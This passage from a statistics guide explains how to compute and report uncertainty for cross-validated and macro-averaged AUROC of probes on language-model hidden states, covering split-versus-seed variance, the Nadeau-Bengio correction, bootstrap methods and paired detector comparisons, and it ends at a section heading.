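Activations for identical texts can differ slightly between graphics cards, batch sizes and numerical precisions. To measure the effect, the evaluator has to recompute the activations and refit the probes. Gulati and Wunder did not isolate this effect. They ran the models with 16-bit weights on GSM8K and 8-bit weights on MATH. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other lost 0.040 to 0.270 in AUROC, but the weight precision, the problems and the length limit all changed at once.

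When they refitted their main probe, a small neural network, without deliberately changing anything, the AUROC changed by about 0.002. They traced this to multithreading in the library that does the matrix arithmetic. Threads can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. On a benchmark of 300 texts, a difference of 0.002 is too small to justify averaging over repeated fits, but another person may not reproduce the third decimal. Recording the software versions and the number of threads is easy.

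Programming errors are a bigger risk, and rerunning the same program with new seeds repeats them. An early version of Gulati and Wunder's code used the wrong size for the attention heads (the parts of a layer whose outputs the probe read), so it cut real heads in half without producing an error message. Writing a second program can expose such mistakes. Gulati and Wunder later compared two programs that computed some of the same results through separate code, and the AUROCs agreed to within 0.00006 for the main kind of probe and 0.002 for a variant.

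### Probe initialisation

A neural network can reach different solutions from different random starting weights. Gulati and Wunder's AUROCs had standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.014 across five initialisations. Adding the largest of these in quadrature to the example benchmark's standard error of 0.026 would raise it to 0.030, and adding the smallest would barely change it.

Those numbers may be too low for the example benchmark. Gulati and Wunder trained on about 7,000 answers per model and dataset and tested on 1,307 to 4,949, while each probe in the benchmark has 240 training texts. They also kept the answers and the split the same across initialisations, so the standard deviations don't include variation from either.

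For their main results, Gulati and Wunder averaged the scores of the five networks and computed one AUROC from the averages. This measures the performance of the five networks used together. If the evaluator plans to deploy a single network, it is better to compute an AUROC for each network and average the five AUROCs.

Logistic regression avoids this source of variation, but that alone is not a good reason to choose it. In Gulati and Wunder's comparison, the networks beat logistic regression in all 84 combinations of model, dataset and settings.

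### Why new splits help more than new seeds

A researcher with time for 20 fits can train 20 times on one split or once on each of 20 splits. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) compared these two options in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*.

They define the evaluation noise of a trained model as its score on the test set minus its true score. To estimate the true score, they set aside far more data than a small study would have, such as 100,000 simulated examples or 600,000 reviews. They then divide the noise into two parts. The shared part is the error common to all fits on a given split, for example because the test examples happen to be easy. The fit-specific part changes with the seed, because different fits get different test examples wrong. For K fits on one split,

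variance of the average noise = shared part + fit-specific part / K

Rerunning with more seeds reduces only the fit-specific part of the variance. A deterministic method has no fit-specific variance, so retraining it on the same split changes nothing, as in the five identical AUROCs above. Rerunning with new splits also reduces the shared part, because the test examples change.

Eve and colleagues express the benefit of repeated splitting as the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to be as precise as the average over K splits. One fold of the example benchmark has 60 texts and a standard error of 0.058. A gain of 5 would make the average as precise as a single test on 300 texts, with a standard error of 0.026.

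They tested both options on 1,000 simulated datasets, with 100 training examples each. They used ridge regression, a small neural network, ExtraTrees (which averages 200 randomised decision trees) and a random-features method (which draws new random inputs for a linear model at every fit).

| Method | Fit-specific share of the noise | Sample gain from 20 fits on one split |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.0 |
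| ExtraTrees | 1% | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 55% | 2.1 |
| Random features | 65% | 2.3 |

Even for the two methods with a lot of fit-specific noise, the standard deviation of the noise was 1.7 to 2.0 times smaller with 20 new splits than with 20 fits on one split. For random features, retraining on one split could never reduce the standard deviation by more than a factor of 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

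### How much repeated splitting gains

In simulations with 1,000 training examples and 20% of the data in each test set, Eve and colleagues found these sample gains:

| Method | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 6.8 | 10 |
| Random features | 8.6 | 15 |

Ridge regression and ExtraTrees approach a gain of 5, which is the gain expected if every split produced the same model. Averaging over many splits would then amount to testing that model on the whole dataset, which is five times as large as one test set. Gains above 5 are possible when fits disagree about which examples they get wrong, because an example's average loss over many fits then varies less than its loss under a single fit.

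The gains on real data reached about 11 after 20 splits. Eve and colleagues trained image classifiers to find cancer in tissue scans, and language models to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. They updated the weights of entire networks and never used a probe on hidden states. They report gains for squared error, accuracy and similar measures, but not for AUROC.

A logistic probe is deterministic and linear, like ridge regression, which suggests a gain near 5. But with 4,096 entries and only 240 training texts, the probe may change more from split to split than ridge regression did with 1,000 examples, so the gain could be higher. Choosing the layer separately for each test fold may also raise it. In the simulations, tuning the neural network over a grid of settings separately for each split raised the gain after 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2, because the selected settings differed between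 splits. For ExtraTrees, tuning selected nearly the same settings every time, and the gain fell from 4.3 to 3.8.

Eve and colleagues drew most of their splits independently, so some examples appeared in several test sets before others had appeared in any. Five-fold cross-validation tests every example once in its first five fits. For one image classifier, the gain after five fits was 6.3 with five-fold cross-validation and 3.5 with independent splits, but after 20 fits the two methods gave similar gains. A single five-fold run of a stable probe may therefore give most of the possible gain.

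Repeated splitting also helps less when data are very scarce. With only five to ten training examples, the gain after 20 splits was between 2.2 and 4.0. Each example then strongly influences the models trained on it, so the errors of different splits are more closely related.

The sample gain covers only evaluation noise and leaves out real differences in quality between the trained models, because Eve and colleagues subtract each model's own true score. Estimating a method's average performance requires averaging over those differences too, which is another reason to change the training data between runs.

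### When to stop splitting

Eve and colleagues propose a statistic called redundancy to predict, after three to five splits, whether more will help. For two splits, the researcher takes the examples that both used for testing and computes the correlation between the two models' losses on them. Redundancy, ω, is the average correlation over all pairs of splits, multiplied by the share of the data in each test set. The sample gain after K splits is then roughly

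gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

With 20 splits, a redundancy of 0.2 gives a gain of 4.2 and a redundancy of 0.05 gives 10.3. High redundancy is a reliable reason to stop. In 243 simulated configurations, none of the runs with redundancy in the highest third after three splits reached a gain of 8 after 20. Low redundancy is a weaker signal, since only about a third of the runs in the lowest third reached a gain of 7.

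Redundancy can't be computed from AUROC, because it requires a separate loss for each example and AUROC compares pairs of examples. The evaluator could compute redundancy from the probe's log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label), but Eve and colleagues did not test whether the result predicts the gain for AUROC. The formula also assumes that the test sets are drawn independently, whereas the folds within one cross-validation run don't overlap.

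For AUROC, it is simpler to look at how much the runs differ. Let s be the standard deviation of the AUROCs from R runs, each with newly drawn folds. For a fixed set of 300 texts, these runs are independent, so s/√R estimates how far their mean is from the mean of infinitely many runs. Once s/√R is down to about 0.005, more runs add little, because combining it in quadrature with a standard error of 0.026 gives only 0.0265. That takes four runs if s is 0.01 and 16 if s is 0.02. Five runs are a reasonable start, although they estimate s only roughly.

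The value of s/√R leaves out the variation between datasets, which corrected variance formulas for cross-validation try to account for.

### Rare training failures

More splits can also reveal that a method occasionally fails. Eve and colleagues compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on the Yelp reviews with 3,000 training examples. XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate on most splits, but it sometimes failed to learn and had very low accuracy. These failures lowered its mean accuracy to about 0.6 points below BERT's.

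A single split ranked BERT first in 24% of 50 repetitions. Enlarging the test set did not help, because the training failure usually did not occur in that split. Averaging over 20 splits raised the share to 56%, a clear improvement, but 28 out of 50 is still consistent with chance. With 1,000 training examples, where BERT led by 2.9 points, one split ranked it first in 68% of repetitions and 20 splits did so in 78%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

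For probes that start from random weights, the evaluator should look at each run's AUROC as well as the mean. If one run in 20 fails, the mean is the AUROC to expect from training once and using the probe without checking it. Someone who would notice a failed run and retrain before deployment needs to know how often runs fail and how well the successful ones do.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the variation in the example benchmark comes from three independent sources. Let D be the standard error due to having only 300 texts, S the standard deviation from drawing new folds, and I the standard deviation from changing the seed. With R splits into folds and J seeds on each,

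standard error = √(D² + S²/R + I²/(R × J))

D is 0.026. If S and I are both 0.01, which is an assumption, the formula gives:

| Plan | Texts | Fits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, one seed | 300 | 5 | 0.030 |
| One split, five seeds | 300 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five splits, a new seed for each | 300 | 25 | 0.027 |
| Twenty splits, a new seed for each | 300 | 100 | 0.026 |
| Five splits, a new seed for each | 600 | 25 | 0.019 |

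Five splits with one seed each are better than one split with five seeds. Both plans take 25 fits, but the first changes both the folds and the seed in every run. Holding the folds fixed makes sense only for measuring the effect of the seed itself. No plan with 300 texts can get below 0.026.

This suggests the following order of spending:

1. Save the texts, labels and activations, and record the software versions. One repeat of the activations and fits is enough to check for numerical problems.
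2. Do five runs with new folds. If the probe starts from random weights, use a new seed in each run. If it is deterministic, spend nothing on seeds.
3. Add runs with new folds until s/√R is below about a fifth of the dataset's standard error.
4. If the detector will be used on newly generated answers, generate and label a second set of answers to the same questions. If the AUROC changes by much more than it does between splits, average over several generations.
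5. If a model supplied the labels, have a person check a sample of them.
6. Spend everything that is left on labelled examples from new questions, starting with the smaller class.

Collecting new examples comes last because the cheaper steps can reveal a problem that more data would not fix, such as bad labels. It should still get most of the budget, because new splits and seeds cannot make up for having only 300 texts.

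## Error bars for a cross-validated and macro-averaged AUROC

The five runs on the example benchmark give mean AUROCs of 0.851, 0.846, 0.857, 0.849 and 0.852, which average 0.851. The 25 fold scores behind these means have a standard deviation of 0.055. The usual formula for the standard error of a mean divides that by √25, which gives 0.011.

The usual formula assumes that the 25 scores are independent, and they are not. The error it gives is less than half of the 0.026 that the Hanley-McNeil formula gives for a finished detector tested on all 300 texts, even though cross-validation added no new texts.

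### Why fold scores depend on each other

Within a run, the probes' training sets overlap, so a few mislabelled texts can lower several fold scores at once. An unusual text can affect all five scores, because it is in the test set for one fold and the training set for the other four.

All five runs test the same 300 texts, divided into different folds each time. If the 25 fold scores were independent, the mean of any five would have a standard deviation of 0.055/√5 = 0.025, but the five run means have a standard deviation of only 0.004. A negative text that outranks most positives lowers the score of whichever fold it lands in, so it lowers every run mean by about the same amount.

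If the 300 texts happen to be easier than average, all five means will be too high, and comparing the runs with each other can't reveal this.

### Why no formula is right for all data

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased (correct on average) for every distribution of the data.

The difficulty comes from the definition of variance. Let m be the cross-validated score and μ its average over many datasets. Then

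variance of m = average of m² − μ²

The evaluator knows m², but also needs an unbiased estimate of μ². The product of two independent scores would provide one, because its average is μ². But the product of two scores from the same dataset averages μ² plus their covariance, and the evaluator can't tell from the data how much of the product is covariance.

For an error rate, which is an average over texts, Bengio and Grandvalet split the variance into three parts. With five folds of 60 texts, it is

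variance = σ²/300 + (59/300) × ω + (240/300) × γ

Here σ² is the variance of the error on one text, ω is the covariance between the errors on two texts in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between the errors on two texts in different folds. The naive estimate, which divides the variance of the five fold scores by five, has the average value

σ²/300 + (59/300) × ω − γ/5

Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, proves that the difference between the two is exactly γ for any number of folds. He expects γ to be positive because the training sets are similar, and a positive γ would make the naive estimate too low.

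Even a tiny γ matters because so many pairs of texts are in different folds. At an error rate of 20%, σ² is 0.16. With 300 texts, a correlation of 0.003 between the errors on any two texts would make the true variance about twice what it would be with independent errors. A correlation that small can't be reliably detected in 300 texts.

The theorem doesn't rule out estimators that are slightly biased but still useful, or ones that are unbiased under extra assumptions about the data or the detector. It also doesn't apply when a second, independent dataset of the same size is available. Half the squared difference between the two cross-validated scores is then an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the variance.

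### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that replaces the unknown correlation between scores with a guess based on the sizes of the training and test sets. Suppose K folds and R runs give KR scores, each with variance v, and that any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/(KR)]

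The first term doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows. The evaluator doesn't know v, and the sample variance S² of the KR scores is too low an estimate of it. Correlated scores lie closer together than independent ones, so the average value of S² is v × (1 − ρ). Dividing the variance of the mean by this gives

variance of the mean = S² × [1/(KR) + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

The remaining step is to choose ρ. Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of the data used for testing, which is 60/300 = 0.2 in the benchmark. This is the correlation between two random test sets of 60 texts if every split produces the same detector, since two such sets share 12 of their 60 texts on average. With this choice, ρ/(1 − ρ) equals the test size divided by the training size:

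variance of the mean = S² × [1/(KR) + test size/training size]

For the example benchmark, the factor in brackets is 1/25 + 60/240 = 0.29. The corrected standard error is 0.055 × √0.29 = 0.030, nearly three times the naive 0.011. With 24 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of scores), a 95% interval extends 2.06 standard errors each way, from 0.79 to 0.91. If the interval is computed on the logit scale and converted back, it runs from 0.78 to 0.90.

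If further runs leave the standard deviation of the fold scores at 0.055, the two errors change as follows:

| Runs | Fold scores | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.028 |

The naive error approaches zero as the number of reshuffles grows, which wrongly implies that reshuffling the same 300 texts often enough would give the true AUROC exactly. The corrected error levels off at 0.055 × √0.25 = 0.0275.

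### How good the approximation is

Nadeau and Bengio made the correction for random subsampling, in which the evaluator draws each test set independently. In repeated K-fold cross-validation, two folds of the same run share no test texts, so applying the correction there is approximate, though common. *PairedCorrectedTTester*, a routine for comparing classifiers in the machine-learning toolkit Weka, cites Nadeau and Bengio and has settings for a run number and a fold number.

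The correction can be checked against a perfectly stable detector, one that comes out the same on every split. The five folds of a run would then be five independent test sets, and the correct standard error would be about 0.026 however many runs there were. The correction would give about 0.039 after one run, 0.029 after five and 0.026 after very many. For such a detector, the corrected standard error is therefore about 50% too large after one run, but only about 10% too large after five.

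When the detector changes from split to split, the correlation can be higher or lower than the guess of 0.2. If the shared training texts lead all the detectors towards the same mistakes, it is higher and the corrected error is too small. If detectors from different splits make largely unrelated mistakes, it is lower, and extra splits help more than the approximation predicts, as Eve and colleagues found.

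The correction also treats all fold scores as equally precise, which fails when grouping makes the fold sizes very uneven. Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, give an extreme case from a benchmark for predicting the biological activity of chemicals. One dataset had test folds of 36, 3 and 6 compounds, with AUROCs of 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56. The plain mean is 0.42, but weighting by the number of positive-negative pairs gives 0.68. The fold of three has two positives and one negative, so without ties its AUROC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The plain mean gives this fold a third of the weight, and correcting for correlation does not fix that.

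On small datasets, the corrected intervals can be very wide. *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior in Implicit Association Tests* (Kothe, Mullen and colleagues, 2026) uses brain recordings and behaviour to predict which of 39 people felt more trapped in their lives. It reports an AUROC of 0.73, with a corrected 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.91. It also uses Nadeau and Bengio's variance to estimate that a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the true AUROC were about 0.70.

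Their interval of ±0.18 is plausibly wide. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives about ±0.16 for an already trained classifier tested on 21 people in one class and 18 in the other.

### What each plus-or-minus figure measures

A paper can report the same 25 fold scores as 0.851 ± 0.004, ± 0.055, ± 0.011 or ± 0.030. Each error bar comes from a standard formula, but the formulas measure different things.

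| Figure | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Standard deviation of the run means, divided by √5 | How far might 0.851 be from the average over unlimited runs on these 300 texts? |
| 0.004 | Standard deviation of the five run means | How much does the mean of one run change with new folds? |
| 0.055 | Standard deviation of the 25 fold scores | How much do scores on 60 texts vary? |
| 0.011 | 0.055/√25 | How precise would the mean be if all 25 scores came from separate datasets? |
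| 0.030 | 0.055 × √0.29 | How far would 0.851 typically move in a new study with 300 new texts? |

The 0.004 helps in deciding whether to do more runs, and the 0.055 gives a rough idea of how misleading a single small test set could be. The 0.011 applies to a study that nobody carried out. To judge whether the detector would do as well on new texts of the same kind, a reader needs the 0.030.

More runs can bring the 0.002 arbitrarily close to zero, but not the 0.030, which comes mostly from the choice of the 300 texts.

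### How often naive intervals miss the true value

Robinson and colleagues describe simulations published by Varoquaux in 2018, in which the standard error over folds considerably underestimated the actual error of cross-validated accuracy. They adapted these simulations to AUROC by drawing 300 examples from two overlapping normal distributions with many features, separated so that a linear classifier would have an AUROC of 0.75. They compared the mean AUROC from three-fold cross-validation with the classifier's AUROC on 10,000 new examples, and repeated this 1,000 times.

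The cross-validated AUROC was often wrong by more than 0.05. A nominal 95% interval based on the naive standard error contained the true value only 79.7% of the time, even though it extended 4.3 standard errors on each side, the multiplier from the t-distribution for three independent scores. The common rule of two standard errors would do much worse. Even if the three fold scores were independent and normally distributed, that rule would cover the true value only 82% of the time, because three scores give such a rough estimate of their spread.

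Robinson and colleagues attribute the shortfall in coverage to the correlation between training sets, but other causes probably contributed. The cross-validated classifiers were trained on 200 examples, while the classifier used to calculate the true value was apparently trained on all 300, so the interval may have been centred too low. A small error in the formula may also have contributed. For fold scores of 0.38, 0.97 and 0.68, they give a standard error of 0.14, which is the result of dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. The usual formula divides by two and gives 0.17. If the simulation used the same calculation as this example, coverage would have been only 93% even with independent folds.

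With three folds and one run, the Nadeau-Bengio correction would make the interval 1.58 times as wide. If the errors kept the shape of a t-distribution, this would raise the coverage from 80% to about 90%, removing most but not all of the undercoverage.

Yousef's simulations are more favourable to the naive estimate. He trained two simple classifiers on 10 to 60 examples per class with two or four features, and repeated cross-validation 1,000 times on each dataset. He had derived a new variance estimator that accounts for the influence of each example, but a naive estimate did better. He computed the naive variance for each run and averaged it over the runs, so repeating cross-validation made the estimate more stable without making it smaller.

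On the example benchmark, the typical standard deviation within a run is 0.060, slightly larger than the 0.055 for all 25 scores together. Yousef's averaged estimate is therefore 0.060/√5 = 0.027, close to the corrected 0.030. Most of the underestimate in the naive 0.011 comes from treating five runs as if they were five datasets.

Yousef does not know why the naive estimate did so well. With two or four features, different training sets may produce similar classifiers, which would leave little correlation to correct for. A probe with 4,096 entries and 240 training texts is more like Robinson and colleagues' high-dimensional classifier, so relying on Yousef's result would be risky.

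### Repeating the whole evaluation on bootstrap samples

An evaluator can avoid guessing the correlation by drawing bootstrap samples of the 300 texts and repeating the whole cross-validation, including the training, on each sample. This bootstrap includes the variation from training on different texts, which the bootstrap for a finished detector omits.

The simplest version would give AUROCs that are too high. A bootstrap sample contains many texts more than once, and ordinary folds would put copies of the same text in both training and test data. In the example benchmark, the probe would have been trained on about 55% of the test texts, including their labels.

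A study of DNA sequences, *Novel features of ARS selection in budding yeast Lachancea kluyveri*, avoids this by changing the order of the steps. On the example benchmark, its procedure would be:

1. Divide the 300 texts into five stratified folds.
2. Within each fold, draw 20 positives and 40 negatives with replacement from that fold's own texts.
3. Run five-fold cross-validation on the resampled folds and record the mean AUROC.
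4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

All copies of a text stay in one fold, so no test text also appears in the training data. However, each probe trains on only about 153 different texts instead of 240. If the detector is still improving with more data, the bootstrap AUROCs will be too low on average, and so will their percentiles. The evaluator can then take only the standard deviation from the thousand AUROCs and centre the interval on the original 0.851.

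The procedure takes 5,000 fits, or 83 minutes at one second per fit. With nested selection among 128 combinations of layer and regularisation strength, it takes about 2.6 million fits, or 30 days. Fixing the layer for the bootstrap would save the time but leave out the variation that comes from choosing it.

When an evaluation averages over hundreds of random splits, repeating them all on every bootstrap sample would take too long. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) developed a faster method in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*. They use a random-effects model to separate the variation between datasets from the variation between splits of the same dataset, so the evaluator no longer needs enough splits on each sample to average out the noise from splitting.

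Their method works for AUROC, among other measures. The interval describes the training method, not the one detector that the evaluator deploys.

Evidence on how well such intervals work for small samples is mixed. *Assessment of predictive performance in incomplete data by combining internal validation* tested a related resampling interval on simulated data with no signal, where a 95% interval should rarely lie above an AUROC of 0.5. With ten features and no missing data, the interval kept the intended 5% error rate. DeLong's test, applied without separate validation data, gave far too many false positives. These results may not carry over to 4,096 features.

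### Keeping groups together

Whatever the method, resampling has to follow the structure of the data. If the benchmark had ten answers to each of 30 questions, the evaluator would resample whole questions, because a new study would use new questions and not just new answers to the old ones.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained logistic probes on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to detect wrong answers to medical questions. Their main test set had 100 facts, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Each of their 1,000 bootstrap samples included either both answers to a fact or neither.

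Mishra and colleagues say that treating the two answers as independent would make the interval too narrow. That is true if the model has learned some facts much better than others. For a well-learned fact, the correct answer gets a high score and the incorrect one a low score, so both raise the AUROC, while neither does for a poorly learned fact. The number of facts then limits the precision.

An interval that ignores the pairs can also be too wide. This happens when some topics raise the scores of both answers. The correct answer's higher score raises the AUROC and the incorrect answer's higher score lowers it, so the effects partly cancel. Drawing whole pairs gives a suitable width in either case.

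Their intervals also leave out the bias from choosing the best layer. For each model and writing style, they report the layer with the highest AUROC on the test facts, which tends to make the reported AUROC too high. The bootstrap measures how much that AUROC would vary with new facts, but it doesn't correct this bias. A median of eight layers had intervals that overlapped with the best layer's, so it was far from certain which layer was best.

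Standard errors based on fold scores handle groups more easily. If all the texts from a question stay in one fold, a fold with several hard questions gets a low score, and the standard deviation of the fold scores includes this variation. DeLong's method misses it because it treats every text as independent. With few groups, however, neither the fold scores nor a group bootstrap can give a reliable standard error. If all the positives come from four questions, for example, they provide only four independent pieces of evidence.

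### Influence functions and nested intervals

Another approach avoids refitting. LeDell and colleagues derived an interval for a cross-validated AUROC using influence functions, which describe how much an estimate would change if one example had slightly more weight. In effect, their method computes the shares from DeLong's method within each fold and combines them over the folds. On one run of the example benchmark, it would give a standard error of about 0.026.

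This takes almost no time, but it assumes that the detectors are stable. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the errors in the classifier's parameters must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. That is reasonable for a logistic regression with five features and thousands of examples. A probe with more weights than training texts doesn't obviously meet this condition, so the interval may leave out some of the variation from training.

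Bates and colleagues proposed a nested interval based on an estimate of cross-validation's squared error. The evaluator holds out one fold, cross-validates on the rest, and takes the squared difference between the cross-validated estimate and the average error on the held-out fold. The evaluator then subtracts an estimate of the part of that squared difference that comes from noise in the held-out fold. The average result over many such comparisons estimates the squared error of cross-validation. Nested cross-validation for choosing a layer also has an inner and an outer loop, but it doesn't produce this interval.

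The nested interval requires a score that is an average over individual examples, such as accuracy. AUROC is an average over pairs of examples, so an evaluator can't use the interval for it without changing the derivation. Cai and colleagues give this restriction as one reason for developing their bootstrap.

| Method | Fits on the benchmark | Works for AUROC | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadeau-Bengio correction, five runs | 25 | Yes | Guesses the correlation from the split sizes |
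| Influence function, one run | 5 | Yes | Assumes a stable detector |
| Bootstrap of the whole evaluation | 5,000 | Yes | Trains on fewer different texts |
| Nested interval | Hundreds or more | Not directly | Needs an average over single examples |

For a logistic probe with a fixed layer, it is a good idea to compute the corrected error first and then check it with the bootstrap, which takes 83 minutes, much less time than labeling 300 texts. If the two differ by a lot, the larger is the safer choice. For a detector that takes hours to train, the corrected error may be the only practical option.

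### The average over several datasets

Many papers test a detector on several datasets and report the macro-averaged AUROC, which weights each dataset equally. The precision of this average depends on whether it is used to estimate performance on only those datasets or on others as well.

Suppose a detector has AUROCs of 0.75, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 on four datasets, each with a standard error of 0.026. The average is 0.85, and if the errors are independent, its standard error is 0.026/√4 = 0.013. This standard error measures how much the average would vary if someone collected new texts for the same four datasets.

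A reader who wants to use the detector on another dataset faces a second source of uncertainty, because the detector works better on some datasets than on others. Let s be the standard error on each dataset, τ the standard deviation of the true AUROC across datasets, and D the number of datasets. In the example, τ is about 0.08.

| What the reader wants to know | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average true AUROC on these four datasets | s/√D | 0.013 |
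| Expected AUROC on a new dataset of the same kind | √[(τ² + s²)/D] | 0.042 |
| True AUROC on one particular new dataset | √[τ² + (τ² + s²)/D] | 0.090 |

The middle figure doesn't require a separate estimate of τ. The standard deviation of the four measured AUROCs, 0.083, already includes both sources of variation, and dividing it by √4 gives a standard error of 0.041. With only four datasets, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors each way, from about 0.72 to 0.98.

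Doubling the number of texts in each dataset would reduce the 0.042 only to 0.041. Using eight datasets instead of four would reduce it to 0.030.

These formulas treat the four datasets as a random sample from the kinds of data the detector will face, but researchers often choose datasets because they are available or because earlier papers used them. Performance can change a lot even between medical exams. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on one set of exam questions, and their AUROC fell by 0.12 on a second set and by 0.21 on a third. This was a harder test than retraining the probes on each dataset, but someone who deploys a finished detector also uses it on new data without retraining.

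The standard error of 0.013 can also be too small even if the average is meant to describe only these four datasets. If the evaluator trains one probe and tests it on all four, an unlucky training set may lower all four AUROCs. If the errors in the AUROCs had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, for example, the standard error of the average would be 0.018.

Some papers show the spread between datasets instead of the precision of the average. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for predicting abrupt changes in 14 systems, such as ocean currents and power grids. The bands in its summary plot are standard deviations across the systems, which show how evenly a method performs. A reader who takes them for standard errors will think the averages are much less precise than they are. If the systems are independent,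 the standard error is smaller by a factor of √14, or about 3.7.

### One dataset or label can dominate the error

As with folds, equal weights let a small, noisy dataset count as much as a large one. Suppose three of the four datasets have standard errors of 0.026 and the fourth has only 24 honest responses, like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' insider-trading follow-up. At an AUROC of 0.85, the larger of the fourth dataset's two Hanley-McNeil standard errors is 0.050. The standard error of the average is then 0.017, compared with 0.013 if all four datasets had standard errors of 0.026, and the fourth dataset accounts for more than half of the average's variance.

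In *Position*, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) found a case where very small classes changed which method ranked first. They studied models that turn electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, into vectors. They kept each model fixed and trained logistic regression on its vectors, as is done for hidden-state detectors. Their macro average gives equal weight to each label within one dataset, just as a macro average over datasets gives equal weight to each dataset.

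One group of 19 labels describes the shape of the ECG signal. In the standard test set, four of these labels have fewer than ten positives, including one with a single positive and two with three each. Berger and colleagues computed the average with and without these four:

| Method | All 19 labels | 95% interval | 15 labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.853 | 0.839–0.866 | 0.847 | 0.833–0.860 |
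| KED | 0.851 | 0.827–0.875 | 0.862 | 0.846–0.876 |
| D-BETA | 0.845 | 0.821–0.868 | 0.855 | 0.841–0.868 |

MERL had the highest average over all 19 labels, but KED came first when the rare labels were excluded. On one label with three positives, MERL scored 0.92 and KED 0.59. That gap adds 0.33/19 = 0.017 to MERL's lead in the average, which was only 0.002 in total, so three patients were enough to decide the order.

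The intervals overlap in both versions, and Berger and colleagues found no significant difference between MERL and the top method on these labels. So the result is weak evidence that KED is better, and stronger evidence that a ranking based on the averages alone can depend on a few examples.

The label with a single positive also shows how a bootstrap interval can be misleadingly narrow. KED scored 0.97 on it (interval 0.96 to 0.98) and MERL scored 0.76 (0.73 to 0.79). Every bootstrap sample with an AUROC for this label contains the same positive, so the interval reflects only the variation among the negatives. A different patient with the same condition could have given a very different AUROC. About 37% of ordinary bootstrap samples would leave out the one positive patient and so have no AUROC for the label.

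Berger and colleagues recommend excluding labels with too few test examples, publishing the score for each label, and giving bootstrap intervals. For 89% of the 28 ECG methods they surveyed, the headline result was the macro average, and for 43%, the main results had no confidence intervals.

Excluding rare labels makes the average more precise, but it then describes only the common ones. For hidden-state detectors, the rarest behaviours may be the most important to catch. An evaluator can leave them out of the average but still report each one separately, with its number of positives and an interval that accounts for that number. The evaluator has to set the minimum number of positives for including a label before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, they could choose between the 19-label and 15-label averages based on which one favours their preferred method.

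## Testing whether one detector is better than another

*Empirical Analysis of Internal Hallucination Detection in Quantized LLMs* (Liu and Xu, 2026) compares a logistic probe with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector lies from each class's mean, adjusted for the spread of the data. On 128 examples from TruthfulQA, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.702 and the logistic probe 0.668. In five later runs with 256 examples each, the logistic probe scored higher on average, with 0.869 against 0.839.

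The two set-ups probably differed in more than size, since both AUROCs rose by well over 0.1. But the reversal could easily be due to chance. With 64 examples per class and a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores, the difference in AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, which is nearly as large as the lead of 0.034.

### One paired difference

An evaluator can compare two detectors in five steps:

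1. Before seeing any scores, name the two detectors and the smallest difference in AUROC that would matter.
2. Give both detectors the same texts, in the same folds.
3. Tune both with equal effort, trying a similar number of settings on the same inner folds.
4. In each test fold, subtract one detector's AUROC from the other's, and average the differences.
5. Compute a 95% interval for the average difference.

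The smallest difference that matters depends on the use. Someone choosing between two probes that both need little compute may care about a difference of 0.01, while a detector that needs ten extra model runs per answer should offer a much larger improvement. Suppose the evaluator of the example benchmark chooses 0.02. If the whole interval lies above 0.02, the improvement is large enough to matter. If it lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02, the detectors are equal for practical purposes. An interval that contains −0.02 or 0.02 leaves open whether the difference matters. For example, an interval from −0.03 to 0.05 includes zero but doesn't show that the detectors are equally good.

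Unequal tuning can create a larger gap between detectors than most papers report. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared many hallucination detectors on the same stored activations. One rival method, a semantic entropy probe, scored 0.889 with a weak penalty on large weights and 0.921 with the strong penalty they used for their own method. The same change raised plain logistic regression at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. Tuning only one of these two detectors could have shifted the gap between them by 0.02 or 0.03 in its favor.

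The number of folds also sometimes differed between methods. Lee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation for their own method, which averages probes from five layers, but three-fold for CLAP, a competing method that learns how to weight the layers. CLAP was therefore trained on two thirds of the data instead of four fifths, which may explain some of why it scored 0.026 lower.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the question

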